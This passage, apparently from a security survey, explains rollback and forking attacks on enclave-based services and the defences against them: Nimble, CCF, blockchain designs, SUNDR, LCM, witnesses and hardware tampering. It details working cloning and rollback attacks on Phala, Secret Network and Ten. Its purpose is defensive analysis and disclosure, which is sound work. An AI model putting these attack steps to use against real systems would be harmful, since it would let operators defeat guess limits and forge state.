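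Each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

*t*ₙ = (Hash(*t*ₙ₋₁), *b*ₙ),

where *b*ₙ is the data at position *n*. The last entry therefore fixes everything that came earlier, and an endorser needs to remember only *t*ₙ and *n*. It has a command to add an entry and a command to read the last one, but no command to go back.

An endorser creates a key pair when it starts and keeps the private key only in memory. The hash of the first endorsers' public keys becomes the permanent identity of that Nimble service. A cloned endorser has a different key, so it does not belong to the group. If the operator restarts an endorser, it loses its key and its entries, and the operator has no saved file to restore.

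A Nimble receipt is a set of signatures from a majority of endorsers on the same answer. Suppose that two of three endorsers, A and B, have recorded the seventh guess while C still has the sixth. An operator who wants a receipt for the old count can get a signature from C but not from A or B, which leaves the operator one short of the majority needed. In the earlier attacks on majority groups, the operator rolled back or cloned the member that two majorities shared, and neither method works on an endorser.

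The operator can still set up a second Nimble service with its own endorsers. That service would have a different identity, so the application has to learn the correct identity from a source the operator does not control. Angel and colleagues assume the identity is public knowledge.

### Recording and reading the guess count

When the seventh guess arrives, the PIN enclave updates its state as follows:

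1. It signs the new state, the ledger's name and the position number 7 with a key that only the PIN enclave holds.
2. It asks a coordinator to append the signed state at position 7.
3. The coordinator writes the entry to cloud storage and sends it to the endorsers. Each endorser checks that its own last position is 6, stores the new entry and signs it.
4. The coordinator collects matching signatures from a majority and returns them as a receipt.
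5. The PIN enclave checks the receipt and tells the user whether the PIN was right.

After a restart, the enclave picks a fresh nonce and requests the last entry. The endorsers sign the entry, its position and the nonce. The enclave accepts the state if a majority signed with this nonce and its own signature on the entry covers the same position. Otherwise it reports a rollback and stops.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a receipt issued when the count was lower. The enclave's own signature prevents the operator from inventing an entry. Because that signature covers the position, the operator also cannot take the genuine entry from position 1, with a count of one, and append it again at position 8.

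The same procedure limits clones of the PIN enclave. If two copies start from a count of six and each tries to record a guess at position 7, at most one can obtain a majority. The attacker gets ten guesses in total, as long as each copy waits for its receipt before answering. The procedure doesn't protect a program that answers questions from memory, because an outdated copy could keep giving old answers unless it makes a fresh read from the ledger each time.

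### A crash between the two writes

Large programs usually keep their data in a separate storage service and put only a hash of it in Nimble. An update then takes two writes, and a crash can happen between them. Angel and colleagues have the application first save its data, together with the new position number and its signature, and then append the hash to Nimble.

Suppose the machine fails after the application has saved version 7 but before it has appended the hash to the ledger. On restart, the application finds version 7 in storage but only position 6 in the ledger. It recognises that the update is unfinished and completes the append with the saved signature. If the original request was delayed and arrives later, it does no harm, because both requests are for position 7 and the ledger accepts only one of them.

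The ledger stores a hash of the chosen version, which prevents the operator from getting two different states accepted as version 7. A hardware counter would not prevent this.

However, the application still computes its new state before committing to the request, which leaves it open to the timing attack that Parno and colleagues described. A developer worried about such leaks would need to record the request itself before processing it, as Memoir and Narrator do.

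Reads can also fail when there is no attack. While new entries are arriving, one endorser may be at position 7 and another at position 8, so the coordinator cannot collect matching signatures. After several failed attempts, it attaches the read to the next append, and each endorser carries out both in one step.

### Replacing endorsers without splitting the ledger

A crashed endorser cannot return, so the provider has to add new ones before too many fail. This creates another opportunity for a fork, because an operator might keep the old set running for an auditor and use the new set for everyone else.

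Take an old set of A, B and C and a new set of D, E and F. The coordinator replaces one with the other in three steps:

1. **Finalize.** It sends the new set's public keys to the old endorsers. Each one signs a statement that contains those keys and its last entry for every ledger, and then erases its private key.
2. **Initialize.** It gives the new endorsers the service's identity, the keys of both sets and a proposed last entry for every ledger. They sign what they have received but do not yet serve requests.
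3. **Activate.** It shows each new endorser the signed statements from a majority of the old set and a majority of the new set. The endorser checks them and begins work.

The old statements may differ, because an endorser can lag behind. If A reports position 7 for the PIN ledger and B reports position 6, the coordinator also supplies the missing entry. D adds it to B's record and checks that the result matches both A's record and the proposed state. An operator who proposes position 6 fails, because D cannot remove an entry from A's record. Any majority of the old set includes an endorser that signed the seventh guess, so the new set cannot start from a state that omits that guess.

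The operator also cannot keep using the old set. It needs final statements from two of the three old endorsers to activate D, E and F, and the endorsers that gave them no longer have keys. The third cannot form a majority. The operator cannot create two successor sets either. Each would need statements from two of the three old endorsers, so at least one endorser would have to name both successors. An endorser names only one when it finalizes, and it repeats the same statement if the coordinator calls it again.

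Angel and colleagues also consider an operator who puts one endorser in both the old and new sets. Nimble's rules forbid this, but suppose the old set is A, B and C and the new set is A, D and E. The operator finalizes B and C, leaves A running and activates D and E. It cannot use A's signature for both histories, because every signature includes the list of keys in the signer's current set. A still signs for A, B and C, while D and E sign for A, D and E. The operator therefore has one of three signatures under the old list and two of three under the new one. It has gained nothing and has lost its spare endorser, so the service will stop if D or E fails.

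A user who was offline during several replacements needs only the original identity, which every set keeps. The user asks for the current list of keys, verifies their attestations, and checks the receipt against the list.

### Speed, size and proof

Angel and colleagues tested Nimble on Microsoft's Azure cloud with three endorsers in separate availability zones, which are groups of data centres that should not fail together. With endorsers in SEV-SNP machines and the ledger in an in-memory store, Nimble handled about 50,000 reads or appends a second without batching. The median delay was under 2.5 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of requests finished in under 3.2 milliseconds. The bottleneck was computing signatures on the endorsers. SGX endorsers were slower, partly because they repeatedly switch between the enclave and the untrusted network software.

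These are best-case figures, because the in-memory store kept only one copy of the ledger and would have lost it in a crash. With Azure Table, a replicated storage service, the median append took 30 to 40 milliseconds and the slowest took up to two seconds. Throughput fell to about 2,600 appends a second because of a limit on the storage account. Reads remained fast because the endorsers hold the last entry, so the coordinator does not have to fetch it from storage.

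Nimble stops serving requests while it replaces endorsers. The pause was 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.14 seconds with a million, and in the larger case the machines exchanged 1.68 gigabytes. A provider could shorten the pause by dividing the ledgers among separate sets of endorsers. A separate monitoring program has to detect the failures, since the coordinator doesn't start a replacement by itself. Microsoft's public repository includes a tool for adding new endorsers by hand.

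The team also adapted the Hadoop file system, which took three person-months and 1,689 lines of code. Some file operations became two or three times slower, but most data-analysis jobs took about as long as before. To limit the slowdown, the system records an entry only once every 100 operations, so a rollback at peak load could undo the latest tens of milliseconds of work.

Nimble has about 2,300 lines of trusted code, including the program that checks receipts for clients. Angel and colleagues report 1,100 lines for ROTE, 5,100 for Narrator, 11,000 for Dinis and colleagues' system and 55,500 for CCF, but caution that the programs use different languages and libraries. Nimble's small size made a machine-checked proof practical. The Nimble team used Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, to prove that the core protocol never gives a valid receipt for an old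 state. The paper gives an informal proof sketch for the replacement of endorsers.

The proof assumes that the enclaves protect their keys. This assumption matters most when the provider updates the endorsers' code, perhaps to fix a security flaw. Customers can inspect both versions and check the attestations, but they cannot tell whether someone exploited the flaw before the old endorsers erased their keys.

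### Losing most of the endorsers

If a network fault cuts off a majority of endorsers, Nimble waits until they return. If a majority crashes, they lose the entries and keys in their memory, and nobody can produce another valid receipt. The full ledger may still exist in cloud storage, but nothing proves that copy is complete, so Nimble stops permanently rather than risk accepting an old state.

Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save the last entries of their ledgers in a place they trust. After a disaster, a customer could ask the provider for a more recent copy, verify its receipts and request a new Nimble service that starts from there. That copy may lack the latest updates, but the provider cannot choose the starting point alone. A customer without a saved copy could accept the provider's version, which might be reasonable after a publicly known natural disaster but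 would be dangerous if the provider had caused the failure.

### A whole ledger inside enclaves

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes CCF, a system that puts far more inside the enclave. Each machine, or node, in a CCF service runs the application, its database and the replication protocol in protected memory. A consortium, such as a group of banks, governs the service, while a cloud provider may operate the machines. CCF is designed on the assumption that the provider could alter or roll back anything on disk.

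One node, the primary, carries out transactions and adds them to the ledger. It summarises the ledger in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. From time to time, the primary signs the root and adds the signature to the ledger as a separate entry. Once a majority of nodes has a copy of that entry, every transaction before it counts as committed.

A CCF receipt contains a signed root and the hashes that connect a transaction to it. For a ledger of eight transactions, three hashes are enough. Anyone can use the receipt offline to confirm that the transaction was at a particular position in the ledger, but not that it was the latest one. A receipt for a Nimble read includes the reader's nonce, so it confirms which entry was last when the reader made the request.

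CCF sends its answer as soon as the primary executes a transaction, before the transaction commits. The answer includes a transaction number that the user can look up later. For a payment, the user can wait for confirmation. The PIN service would have to withhold its answer until the guess commits, because otherwise the attacker could learn the result and a crash of the primary could then erase the guess.

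Restarting a node from an old file gains the operator little, because a restarted CCF node has to join as a new one. The operator might instead cut off a node that is still running. Any node can answer reads from its own copy of the data, and all nodes hold the service's shared key, so an isolated node could give old answers that appear to come from the service. Wilde and colleagues explain that a client can detect this from the view, a number the node reports when the client connects. The client has to know the current view from another source. The view changes when the nodes choose a new primary, not with each transaction, so a client may also have to compare transaction numbers to notice a node that has fallen behind within one view.

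### Disaster recovery under a new identity

Unlike Nimble, CCF can resume after it has lost most of its nodes. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes a procedure that rebuilds the service from a ledger file on disk:

1. The operators start one or more nodes in recovery mode, each with a surviving copy of the ledger. The nodes read the public entries, and the recovered service receives a new identity certificate.
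2. The operators compare the copies and select the one with the highest signed position. In the documentation's example, they choose a ledger that reaches position 243 over one that ends at 203.
3. The consortium's members vote on whether to accept the recovered service.
4. Enough members submit their recovery shares, which are pieces of the secret needed to decrypt the private entries. Once the number of shares reaches a set threshold, the service can decrypt its data and reopen.

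The members' vote names both the service's old identity and its new one. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, this ensures that the members recover the right service, helps later auditors and avoids forks. The ledger records both identities, and the service also counts how many times it has been recovered.

The recovered ledger may still be old. The operator controls the disks and could withhold the copy that ends at 243, leaving the members to approve the one that ends at 203. CCF cannot detect this. Howard and colleagues describe the recovery as best-effort and note that a committed transaction is final except after a disaster recovery. A user who had kept a receipt for transaction 230 could prove that something was missing, but would have to come forward.

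Because the recovered PIN service has a new identity, a phone that checks for the old certificate will not accept it as the same service, so an operator cannot quietly restore an old guess count. The user, or whoever distributes the new certificate, can ask why the identity changed. This protection fails if the phone accepts any certificate it receives or if the operator controls enough members to approve the recovery. A risk remains even when the members are honest, because they may have no independent way to check that the old service has stopped.

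Howard and colleagues named two commercial services built on CCF, Azure Confidential Ledger and Azure Managed CCF. Microsoft is withdrawing Managed CCF and recommends that its customers move to Confidential Ledger.

### Four defences in blockchain systems

A public blockchain seems to solve the problem of the single operator because many independent parties maintain it. Enclave-based blockchains usually run smart contracts, programs that process transactions recorded on the blockchain. The enclave keeps a contract's data private, and the blockchain fixes the order of its transactions.

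Wilde and colleagues examined how 29 such designs prevent forks. They began with 41 from two earlier surveys, excluded those that were archived, had no working enclave or lacked English documentation, and added one further system, Ten. Many designs combine several defences:

| Defence | Designs | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave keeps no changing state | 16 | Prevents rollback | Cannot run programs that depend on past events |
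| The enclave gets a new key at every start | 7 | Distinguishes clones | Someone must keep track of the valid keys |
| A fixed set of clients checks the state | 2 | Detects rollback | All clients must stay online and trust one another |
| The enclave ties its state to the blockchain | 21 | Can prevent rollback and cloning | Depends on the blockchain's speed and finality |

An enclave that saves no state cannot be rolled back, but an operator can still gain by running clones if the program uses random numbers. In one mining scheme, an enclave completes a useful task and then draws a number that decides whether the miner may propose the next block. A dishonest miner can run the same task in several enclaves and submit the best draw. In FastKitten, a fixed set of clients signs the state they expect, so an old state would not match. But if the contract is a lottery, the operator can start two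 copies from the current state, let each draw a winner and publish the result it prefers.

Designs tie an enclave's state to the blockchain in three ways. Some have a restarted enclave replay every transaction. Others include the current block number in each answer so that the client can judge how recent the answer is. The rest write the state, or a hash of it, to the blockchain, which accepts an update only if it follows from the last recorded state.

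Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes, which is far too slow for a service that must record each PIN guess before answering. Most of the designs avoid this delay by using a faster blockchain or by writing to one less often.

The operator also carries the blocks to the enclave and can withhold the newest ones. Unless the enclave takes part in running the blockchain, it needs a connection to at least one honest participant. An enclave can instead state its block number in every answer and let its clients check it, but then each client needs its own connection to an honest participant. Some designs let the client specify a range of acceptable block numbers, but the operator can then keep the enclave at the oldest block in that range and hide later transactions.

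### Attacks on Phala, Secret Network and Ten

Wilde and colleagues found five of the 29 designs open to forking. Four were open only to cloning, and one to both cloning and rollback. They tested attacks on three that were in use or had a public test network.

On Phala, a single enclave usually runs each contract. Users can change the contract's state through the blockchain or send a direct query, which is faster and free. Researchers demonstrated the attack on a contract that stores one true-or-false value, initially false. They started a second copy of the enclave from the first copy's sealed data and gave it no new blocks. A transaction then changed the value to true. When a client asked for the value, the operator passed the query to the isolated copy, which returned false. The client could not tell which copy had produced the response, because it contained no block number.

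About every 45 seconds, Phala's enclaves send a signal that includes the current block number, but a contract's enclave does not check whether it is receiving these signals from others. Wilde and colleagues recommend adding this check and including the latest block number in every answer. Phala's white paper had already proposed including the block number.

The attack on Secret Network needs only one enclave. An enclave there can run several contracts with identical code, each with its own address and state. A query contains an encrypted hash of the contract's code, but the contract's address is unencrypted. The team created two counters with the same code, both at 1, and raised one to 2. They then changed the address in a query for the raised counter, and the enclave returned the other counter's value of 1. Putting the address inside the encrypted part of the query would prevent this swap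 but not rollback, which earlier researchers had demonstrated on the same network.

Ten uses enclaves to decide who may propose the next batch of transactions. Each enclave draws a random number, and the lowest number wins. Operators pay a fee to register an enclave, which should make extra draws expensive. But an operator can register one enclave, let it seal its keys to a file and then start any number of clones from that file. If ten operators run one enclave each, each should win a tenth of the time. If one of them runs ten copies, it makes ten of the 19 draws and wins about 53 per cent of the time. The team tested two clones and showed that both could produce proposals. They could not measure how often a real operator would win, because Ten's software was incomplete and did not return the random numbers. They suggest recording on Ethereum a fresh key for each running enclave and rejecting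 proposals from any other.

The attacks show that a shared ledger protects only the steps that are checked against it. Phala and Secret Network kept a consistent record of transactions, but their direct queries bypassed it. On Ten, the ledger rejected proposals based on old blocks but did not check how many enclaves had drawn numbers under one registration. The team reported the flaws to all three projects.

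### Mixing old and new entries

An enclave that reads its data from a blockchain can still receive some data that is older than the rest. *Revisiting Rollbacks on Smart Contracts in TEE-protected Private Blockchains*, by Lew, Torres and colleagues, studies this problem in Fabric Private Chaincode, which runs contracts in SGX enclaves on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for organisations that know one another.

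One example is a contract that stores a secret and a list of people who may read it. Alice removes Bob from the list and then stores a new secret. Bob works with the operator of one of the computers that run the contract. When Bob asks for the secret, the operator gives the enclave the old list and the new secret. Both are genuine and correctly encrypted, so the enclave accepts them, finds Bob on the list, and reveals a secret he was never allowed to see. If the operator had restored both the list and the secret to the same earlier time, Bob would have received only the old secret.

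The contract could store all its data as one item, but two transactions in the same block would then often conflict. Another proposal used a separate enclave to follow the blockchain and certify each item. Fabric's developers abandoned that idea because the enclave would have had to duplicate much of the blockchain's checking code.

Lew and colleagues instead summarise the contract data in a Merkle tree. Before calling the contract, a client collects signed roots from several organisations and passes them to the enclave. The enclave accepts an item only if it matches the agreed root. Even if Bob obtained an old root, he could no longer combine the old list with the new secret. With this change, the system kept up to 95 per cent of its original throughput.

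This would still not protect a PIN limit. In Fabric, the enclave runs the contract and returns its answer before the transaction enters the blockchain, and the client may choose not to submit it. An attacker could make a guess, read the answer and discard the transaction, so the recorded count of guesses would not rise.

### Blocks that can be reversed

Some blockchains can drop a block after accepting it. On Bitcoin, two participants may add different blocks at almost the same time, which leaves the blockchain with two valid endings until the participants extend one and abandon the other. Wilde and colleagues point out that an operator can use this interval to fork an enclave without forging anything.

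One example is BITE, a service whose enclave reads Bitcoin's blocks and tells users their balances. Suppose a user's payment appears in only one of two competing blocks. The operator runs two copies of the enclave and gives each a different block. Both copies hold valid data with the same block number, but they report different balances, and the operator chooses which answer the user sees.

A temporary split in the blockchain has longer-lasting consequences if an enclave consults it only once. An enclave that registers during the split might find no earlier record of itself, although one exists on the other branch. Both copies of the enclave would then keep running after the blockchain had settled on a single history. Narrator therefore registers its enclaves on a blockchain whose records are final.

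Nine of the designs that Wilde and colleagues studied also use a ledger with final entries, but finality has limits. They warn that Secret Network's type of blockchain offers little protection against a long-range attack, in which someone rewrites the history from a distant point in the past. An enclave that has been offline for a long time may have no way to tell that the history was rewritten.

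For a blockchain without finality, Wilde and colleagues recommend that the enclave include both the number and the hash of its latest block in every answer. Competing blocks have the same number but different hashes, so the hash lets a user see which branch an answer came from, if the user has an honest source for the branch that survived.

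## Can users detect a fork that nothing prevents?

The operator cannot roll back a user's own phone or laptop. If every client remembers a little of what it last saw, users can catch an operator that shows them different histories, even if the enclaves have no counter, helper group or blockchain. Detection is weaker than prevention, because the fork still happens and somebody may act on a false answer before anyone notices.

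The idea comes from research on file servers without enclaves. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, proposed fork consistency, which guarantees that if the server hides even one change from a user, that user and the user who made the change never see each other's later changes. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, turned this into a working network file system. They designed it with software projects in mind that keep their source code on a hosting company's machines, where an intruder could insert a flaw into programs that millions of people run.

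### Two users with different histories

Suppose Alice and Bob share a password store that runs in an enclave. After six operations, Alice changes a server's password and receives a confirmation. The operator has kept a second copy of the enclave from before the change and connects Bob to that copy. Bob asks for the password and gets the old one.

The users would like the store to be linearizable. In 2007, Cachin, shelat and Shraer, in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, set out the definition. Operations are linearizable if they fit into a single sequence that meets two conditions:

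- If one operation finished before another began, it comes first in the sequence.
- Every operation returns the result that the service would give if it ran them one at a time in that order.

No such sequence exists here. Alice's change finished before Bob's request began, so it has to come first, but then Bob should have received the new password.

Fork-linearizability, a later name for fork consistency, allows each client *i* to have its own sequence *π*ᵢ. Each sequence must contain every operation the client completed and meet the two conditions above. If an operation appears in both *π*ᵢ and *π*ⱼ, exactly the same operations must precede it in both.

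The forked password store meets this weaker standard so far. Alice's sequence contains the first six operations and her change, and Bob's contains the first six and his request. If Bob then saved a new password and the operator let Alice see it, his save would appear in both sequences. Alice's change would come before it only in her sequence, which would break the last condition. The operator therefore has to hide everything Bob does from Alice, and everything Alice does from Bob, for as long as they use the store. Alice and Bob can expose the fork by comparing their latest operations over the phone.

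Li and colleagues describe a deliberately simple design that lets clients detect a fork. The server keeps a list of all operations, and each user signs every new operation together with the whole list before it. Before adding an operation, a client downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that its own last operation is there. If the server hides Alice's change from Bob, Bob signs a list without it, and Alice's client rejects that list. SUNDR itself replaces the growing list with hashes and version numbers.

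One attack remains undetectable. If Alice changes a password and goes offline, the server can discard her change, and Bob cannot know that she was ever there. Li and colleagues state that no design can do better without a trusted party online. They suggest a small trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that any fork between them began within the last five seconds.

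SUNDR-style protocols can send a lot of data and leave clients waiting when the server has no trusted part. Cachin and colleagues estimated that the original protocol would send 380 megabytes per operation with 10,000 users, and they reduced this to 40 kilobytes. They also proved that a client must sometimes wait for another client to finish. If Alice's laptop crashes during a write, Bob may wait forever, because he cannot distinguish a crash from a slow network.

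### How Lightweight Collective Memory works

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* applies the idea to enclaves. In its system, LCM, the enclave carries out the operations, so clients do not have to check one another's work. At the start, an administrator attests the enclave and gives it and all the clients a shared communication key.

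Each client remembers the number of its last operation, a hash of the history up to that point, and the highest operation number that it knows a majority of clients to have seen. Suppose Carol also uses the password store. Of the first six operations, Alice's last was number 4, Carol's was 5 and Bob's was 6. Alice's password change then works as follows:

1. Alice's client sends her request with her name, the number 4 and the hash *h*₄, all encrypted with the shared key.
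2. The enclave looks up Alice in a table of every client's last operation. If the entry does not match 4 and *h*₄, the enclave stops.
3. It carries out the request *o* as operation 7 and extends the hash chain: *h*₇ = Hash(*h*₆ ‖ *o* ‖ 7 ‖ Alice).
4. It enters 7 and *h*₇ in Alice's row and notes that she has confirmed receiving the reply to operation 4. It then encrypts its state and the table and gives them to the operator to store.
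5. It sends Alice the result, the new number and hash, the hash *h*₄ that she sent, and the latest majority figure.
6. Alice's client checks that the returned *h*₄ matches its own and then stores 7 and *h*₇.

If the operator now restores the state from after operation 6, Alice's next request carries the number 7 while the enclave's table has 4, so the enclave stops. But the operator can connect Bob to this restored copy, and the enclave will accept him because his last operation was number 6. Once Bob has completed an operation there, neither he nor Alice can move to the other's copy without causing a mismatch in number and hash.

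An ordinary crash could cause the same mismatch if it stopped a reply from reaching the client. The client therefore marks a repeated request as a retry, and the enclave keeps its last result for each client so it can resend the reply.

The enclave's alarm must pass through the operator, who can discard it. Alice may notice only that the store has stopped answering, and the operator can then send her request to the right copy.

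LCM's published algorithm also seems to leave a small gap. If the operator delivers the same request from Bob to both copies before Bob has received a reply, both will accept it, and Alice can see an operation that Bob issued after the fork. Bob's next request will match only one copy, so the operator cannot keep doing this. LCM never makes one client wait for another, and the proof by Cachin and colleagues suggests that no such protocol can meet the strict definition of fork-linearizability.

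### When an operation becomes stable

Alice can use the majority figure to check whether others share her history. Her operation 7 becomes stable with respect to Bob once he completes a later operation on the same copy, because his history then includes hers. Suppose Bob reads the password as operation 8. His next request, operation 9, carries the number 8, which confirms that he received the reply. When Alice makes operation 10, the enclave can report that operation 7 is stable among a majority, since she and Bob are two of the three clients.

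Two branches of a fork cannot both have a majority of the clients, so the operations that are stable among a majority form one linearizable history. If the operator isolates Alice, her figure stops rising, while Bob's and Carol's can keep rising. The LCM paper suggests that a client wait until a critical operation is stable among a majority before relying on it. Clients can send dummy requests at intervals to keep the figure rising. However, Alice would see the same thing if Bob and Carol were offline, so a figure that has stopped rising gives her a reason to contact them but doesn't prove an attack.

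### What LCM costs

The designers tested LCM on a desktop computer with up to 32 simulated clients, and half of the requests were writes. With batching, LCM reached 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same store in an enclave without rollback protection. It added 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. A version that incremented a simulated hardware counter for every operation handled about 12 operations a second, and LCM was 96 to 2,063 times faster.

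In those tests, the server did not wait for writes to reach the disk, so a power cut could erase operations that clients had already recorded. LCM would then treat an honest operator as an attacker. When the server did wait for every write, LCM with batching reached 0.71 to 0.75 of the throughput of the unprotected store with batching. A service that has to survive crashes should therefore expect to lose a quarter or more of its throughput.

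LCM needs no hardware counter, so it is easier to move between machines than the counter-based designs. The old enclave attests the new one, sends it the key and state, and stops serving requests. If the operator secretly keeps the old copy running, the clients' records limit its use as they would after any other fork.

### Where client memory falls short

LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another. They share one key, so a single dishonest client could give it to the operator, who could then forge replies to everyone else. LCM therefore does little to protect the PIN service, where the person guessing is a client who works with the operator and is willing to discard any record of earlier guesses. The phone's real owner might detect the rollback later, but by then the attacker would have the backup key.

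LCM also requires the administrator to add each new client to the enclave's table, and removing a client means giving all the others a new key. This is manageable for a team but not for a public service with millions of users.

A client can also lose its record of recent operations. If Alice restores her laptop from last week's backup, the laptop sends an old number and hash, and the enclave stops as if the operator had rolled it back. SUNDR users who change computers likewise must carry over both their private key and the number of their last operation. A user who has lost everything has no earlier history to compare.

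To detect a fork, even clients that keep a complete history need a way to communicate that the operator does not control. These clients may all belong to one person. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable records of conversations with language models, compares signed summaries across a user's own devices. It must also distinguish a fork by the server from a branch that the user started on purpose. A monitor of a training run could be a client in the same sense, as a later section discusses.

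None of this limits the harm done before the clients compare what they have seen. Bob can correct an old password once he learns of it, but he cannot take back a payment or a secret released because of a false answer.

### Independent witnesses

Users who do not know one another can leave the comparison to outside organisations. This is common practice for transparency logs, which are public ledgers that let anyone check what a central service has told its users. The log's operator regularly signs a head, a short statement of the log's length and the root of its Merkle tree. Two signed heads that give the same length but different roots prove that the operator has forked the log.

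One large example is the Go Checksum Database, where Google records a hash of every version of the public packages it distributes for the programming language Go. Source Spotter, an independent checking service, listed about 50.1 million verified entries on its *Checksum Database Auditor* page in February 2026. Programmers can upload the head stored on their own computers, and Source Spotter checks whether it belongs to the same history as the entries it verified.

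Witnesses make this comparison before users see the head. A witness stores the latest head it has signed for each log. To get a new head signed, the log's operator must supply a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that shows the new log begins with the entire old one. The witness checks the proof and signs the new head. It never reads the entries, so it can serve many logs with few resources.

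*Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public service, run by Valsorda's company Geomys, where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. The look-up program accepts a key only if it is in the log and two of three witnesses have signed the log's head. The witnesses are Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. Collecting their signatures adds less than a second to an update.

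Any two pairs of these three witnesses share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 member, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting heads. But the shared member can be Geomys, and if it were dishonest, it could show one head to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad and sign both itself, giving each head two valid signatures. Valsorda writes that a fork requires a quorum of witnesses to collude with the log, but by this count one is enough. Those who monitor the log could guard against this attack by requiring all three signatures.

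Valsorda makes the same kind of calculation for a policy that accepts signatures from any three of ten witnesses. Monitors would then have to see heads signed by at least eight to guarantee one witness in common (3 + 8 − 10 = 1), and that witness would have to be honest.

The number of organisations matters more than the number of machines. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated witness devices that trusted custodians hold around the world, but one organisation, TrustFabric, operates the whole network. The infrastructure is also new. An undated Transparency.dev page lists TrustFabric's test witnesses and describes its production witness as still in preparation.

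An enclave service could use witnesses to prevent forks as well as detect them. If the PIN enclave waited for enough witness signatures before answering the seventh guess, a rolled-back copy could not get the same witnesses to sign a different seventh guess. The witnesses would act like the endorsers behind Nimble's receipts, except that independent organisations would run them. Every guess would take up to a second longer, and the service would stop if too many witnesses were offline.

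A signature on a head doesn't prove that the head is recent. Valsorda's first version let the operator hide recent entries from monitors by giving them an earlier head, and he fixed this by adding a check on when the witnesses signed. A look-up also proves only that a key is somewhere in the log, so the operator can answer with a key that its owner has since replaced. Owners can find false keys in the log, but only if someone reads it.

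The protection also depends on the user's software checking the proofs correctly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-56864* describes a flaw that let a malicious checksum database and a cooperating download server give a Go programmer code that was not in the log, so nobody could have found the substitution by examining the log.

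## Do the defences hold if the operator tampers with the hardware?

Most of the defences fail if the operator can tamper with the machines, because they rely on an enclave's signatures and the data it holds in memory. In 2025, researchers undermined both on current servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. A ledger can still maintain a single history if enough of its endorsers run on machines the operator cannot tamper with, but it cannot protect the secrets of an enclave on the operator's hardware.

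### What each defence assumes

Nimble excludes physical attacks, and its proof assumes endorsers keep their keys secret. ROTE tolerates up to *f* members with broken processors, provided the administrator has chosen a large enough *f*. Dinis et al. and Keshavarzi et al. let members return with old state but assume they otherwise run the attested program. LCM's clients keep their own records but rely on the enclave to keep their shared key secret. SUNDR and the witnesses for transparency logs are the least exposed, since neither depends on an enclave.

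### What a stolen attestation key allows

Intel certifies a key for each server processor, and that key certifies the one that signs attestation reports. A customer verifies a report by following the chain of signatures back to Intel. Anyone who extracts the processor's key can certify their own signing key and issue reports about software that isn't running in an enclave, and those reports will pass the customer's check.

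An operator could use such a key to forge a Nimble endorser. The operator would write an ordinary program that answers like an endorser but can also go back to an earlier entry, then issue a report for it with the published endorser's measurement. The report would pass the customer's check, and the program could then sign two different seventh guesses. A forged ROTE member could likewise report any number the operator chose.

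A stolen attestation key does not reveal the private keys of endorsers already in service, so the operator has to introduce forged endorsers when it sets up the group or replaces a failed member. The operator can use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of forged endorsers, but those reports will all identify the same processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to an identifier unique to the chip. If a customer insists on five different processors, the operator must steal a separate key for each forged member.

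The application is also exposed. If the PIN enclaves share backup keys with any new enclave that attests correctly, the operator can use a forged enclave to request the keys, without rolling anything back.

### How many endorsers the operator has to forge

Suppose a Nimble service has five endorsers, A to E, its receipts need three signatures, and C is a forgery. A, B and C sign the entry for the seventh guess, which the operator keeps from D and E. The PIN enclave then restarts, sends a fresh nonce and asks for the last entry. D and E sign the entry for the sixth guess, the latest they know of, and C signs it too. A single forged endorser is therefore enough to give the enclave a valid receipt for an old count.

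The damage grows with the number of forgeries. With one forgery, the operator needs two genuine endorsers for each history, and a genuine endorser never returns to an earlier state. A and B can support one series of ten guesses, and D and E another. With two forgeries, each history needs only one genuine endorser, so the remaining three can support three series. With three forgeries, the operator needs no genuine endorsers and can start a new series as often as it likes.

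In general, if *k* of *n* endorsers are forgeries and a receipt needs *q* signatures, the operator can maintain

⌊(*n* − *k*) / (*q* − *k*)⌋

separate histories, where the brackets mean rounding down and *k* is less than *q*. For the PIN service with its limit of ten guesses, this gives:

| Forged endorsers out of five | Guesses if receipts need three signatures | Guesses if receipts need four |
|---|---|---|
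| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | No limit | 20 |
| 4 | No limit | No limit |

Requiring a fourth signature makes the group safe against two forgeries, at the cost in availability described earlier.

### Old memory in a running enclave

An operator with physical access can also roll back an enclave without restarting it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, but the encrypted data sits in separate memory chips. If the operator puts an earlier version back at the same address, the processor may decrypt it and continue from the old value.

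The original SGX for personal computers stopped physical attackers from replaying old memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, manufacturers dropped this protection when they moved enclaves to servers, where the amount of protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel (2026) says in a technical paper on memory protection that both of its server memory modes stop software from replaying old memory, but neither stops a physical attacker from doing so.

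The stronger of the two modes attaches a short authentication code to each 64-byte block of memory. Intel's list of the code's inputs includes the encrypted data, a value derived from the address, and a secret key, but no version number. If the operator puts an old block and its old code back at the same address, the block should therefore pass the check, for the same reason that an old sealed file does.

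This undermines designs that avoid rollback by keeping everything in memory. An endorser has no saved file for the operator to restore, but the operator could restore an earlier copy of its memory. If the operator returned it from position 7 to position 6, the endorser could sign a different seventh guess with its genuine key, and it would count as a forgery in the table above. The protocols of Dinis and colleagues would not mark the endorser's replies as suspicious, because it would not have rerun its start-up code. Signal's team designed SVR3 with this kind of attack in mind, but only for a limited number of machines.

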